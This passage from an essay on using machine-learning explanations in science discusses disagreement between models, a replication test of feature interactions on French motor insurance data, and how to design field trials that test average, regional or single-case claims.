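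A scientist can report this variation and draw conclusions from it. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes methods that report the range of an input's importance over a whole Rashomon set. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) does something similar with effect curves, treating agreement between models as strong evidence of a stable property of the phenomenon and disagreement as a sign that the data don't determine the input's effect in that part of the input space.

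The first half of this reading is less safe than the second, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake, particularly when inputs are correlated. If every good model uses drainage as a stand-in for nitrogen, their explanations will match but will all be wrong about the cause. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that using attributions to choose inputs can preserve a model's accuracy without preserving the correct mechanism.

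### Interactions that reappear in new data, and one that doesn't

Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, checked interactions on data that had played no part in finding them. They worked with 678,013 French motor insurance policies and nine inputs, which form 36 possible pairs. They trained one model on about 180,000 policies and a second on another 180,000. For each pair of inputs, they made a table of the first model's average predictions and subtracted the main effects, so that only the interaction remained. They did the same for the second model and calculated how much of the first table it reproduced:

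share reproduced = (sum of r₁ × r₂ over all cells) / (sum of r₁² over all cells)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the entries of the two tables, and common cells are weighted more heavily than rare ones. The share is 1 if the tables are identical, ½ if the second has the same pattern at half the strength, and about 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Gao and Sun also require a minimum strength, because two models can match closely on an interaction too weak to matter.

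They repeated the whole procedure on five random divisions of the data:

| Interaction | Average rank by strength in the first model | Share reproduced by the second | Times confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle age and brand | 1.0 | 78% to 106% | 5 of 5 |
| Driver age and claims history | 2.2 | 43% to 89% | 5 of 5 |
| Vehicle age and region of France | 4.6 | 3% to 21% | 0 of 5 |
| Driver age and population density | 15.4 | −13% to 82% | 2 of 5 |
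| Vehicle brand and fuel | 20.0 | 59% to 159% | 5 of 5 |

An interaction's strength in one model was a poor guide to whether it would reappear in the other. The interaction between vehicle age and region was among the strongest, but the models differed on which regions had more claims for new cars. Each model learned its regional corrections from only a few hundred to a few thousand new cars per region. The corrections were about equally large in both models but mostly didn't match, so an average over all regions would have hidden this difference.

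The strongest interaction came mainly from one small region of the input space, new cars of a brand coded B12. In one of the divisions, the first model predicted 2.3 times as many claims for these cars as the separate effects of age and brand would suggest, and the second model predicted 2.0 times as many. The raw data also support this regional explanation, so a reader can check it without trusting any model. New B12 cars had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older B12 cars and between 0.10 and 0.19 for other brands' new cars.

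The procedure confirmed more interactions when it had more data. It confirmed 6.6 pairs on average with 20,000 policies per model, nine with 50,000, and 12 with the full data. At the smallest size, only about two of the seven strongest pairs in the first model were among those confirmed. A scientist with a small dataset who interprets the top of such a list is therefore likely to be interpreting noise.

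These models were boosted trees, but Gao and Sun also tested neural networks on simulated data. In a simulation with three true interactions, the procedure found exactly those three in all 60 runs with networks. A harder simulation added noisy copies of the two interacting inputs. With networks, the procedure found only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs. In 19 of 20 runs with boosted trees and 50 inputs, it also confirmed two false pairs involving the copies. Both tree models contained the false interactions, so replication couldn't remove them.

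The insurance policies also came from a single portfolio. The check shows that the B12 pattern isn't an accident of which policies went into the first model, but it doesn't show whether the pattern would hold in another country or a later year, or why new B12 cars have more claims. The cause could be the cars themselves, their drivers or the way people use them.

### Choosing a summary for a scientific purpose

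The best summary depends on what the scientist wants to claim, and so does the experiment that would test it.

| Claim | Summary | Gain | Loss | Direct test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general regularity | One average effect | Draws on all the data | Exceptions and opposite effects | Change the input at random across the whole population |
| The conditions under which it holds | A few regional effects | Shows where the effect weakens or reverses | Precision, and certainty about the boundary | Fix the rule first, then run the experiment on both sides of it |
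| The account of one case | A local effect or attribution | Detail about that case | Generality and stability | Change the input in that case or in copies of it |

The agronomist could test the first two claims in one field trial by giving one extra unit of water to a random half of 400 plots. Suppose yields otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 3. If the yield function is right, the extra water should raise the yield by an average of 1 (standard error 0.3). On the 31% of plots with nitrogen below −0.5, it should reduce the yield by an average of 1.3 (standard error 0.54). On the rest, it should raise the yield by an average of 2.0 (standard error 0.36).

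The difference between the two regions, 3.3, would be easy to detect in this trial because the interaction is strong. If the interaction were a quarter as strong, the expected difference would be 0.8 with a standard error of 0.65, and the trial would probably be inconclusive. The agronomist also has to choose the boundary at −0.5 before she sees the new yields, because otherwise she could move it to wherever the difference happened to be largest.

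A second trial on a different farm would be even more informative. On a farm where nitrogen averages −0.7, the average effect of water falls from 1 to −0.4, so someone who had claimed a general benefit would be wrong. The regional effects change much less, from −1.3 to −1.8 on the poor plots and from 2.0 to 1.5 on the others, and neither changes sign. A scientist who wants a result that holds in new populations may therefore do better with regional claims, even though they are harder to establish. To test whether nitrogen causes the difference between the regions, she would also have to add it to some of the poor plots at random and see whether water starts to help there.

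To explain a single case, a scientist first has to decide what to compare it with. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) uses a simulated outcome to which one input contributes its own value, which averages 2. When that input equals 2, its contribution is 2 compared with a baseline of zero and 0 compared with the average case. Both numbers are correct. A doctor who asks why a patient's risk is high has to say whether she means higher than the average patient's, a healthy person's, or the same patient's last year.

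Even the best possible predictor outputs only m(x), the average outcome among everyone with the same measured inputs. Its local effects are therefore averages too, and don't describe an individual. A local explanation of the network would be the same for two patients with identical records, even if they respond to a drug in opposite ways because of something nobody recorded.

An explanation of a single case is easier to test if the case can be repeated. A geneticist can grow many copies of one yeast strain and change one gene in half of them. The agronomist could divide the plot with w = 1 and n = −0.7 into strips and give half of them more water. If the strips' yields vary with a standard deviation of 1, she would need about 100 strips to estimate the effect with a standard error of 0.2, which is still half the size of the predicted effect of −0.4. A doctor can sometimes alternate two treatments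 in the same patient, if the condition is chronic and the effects wear off. A flood or a death can't be repeated, so a scientist can only look at similar cases, and the claim then becomes regional.
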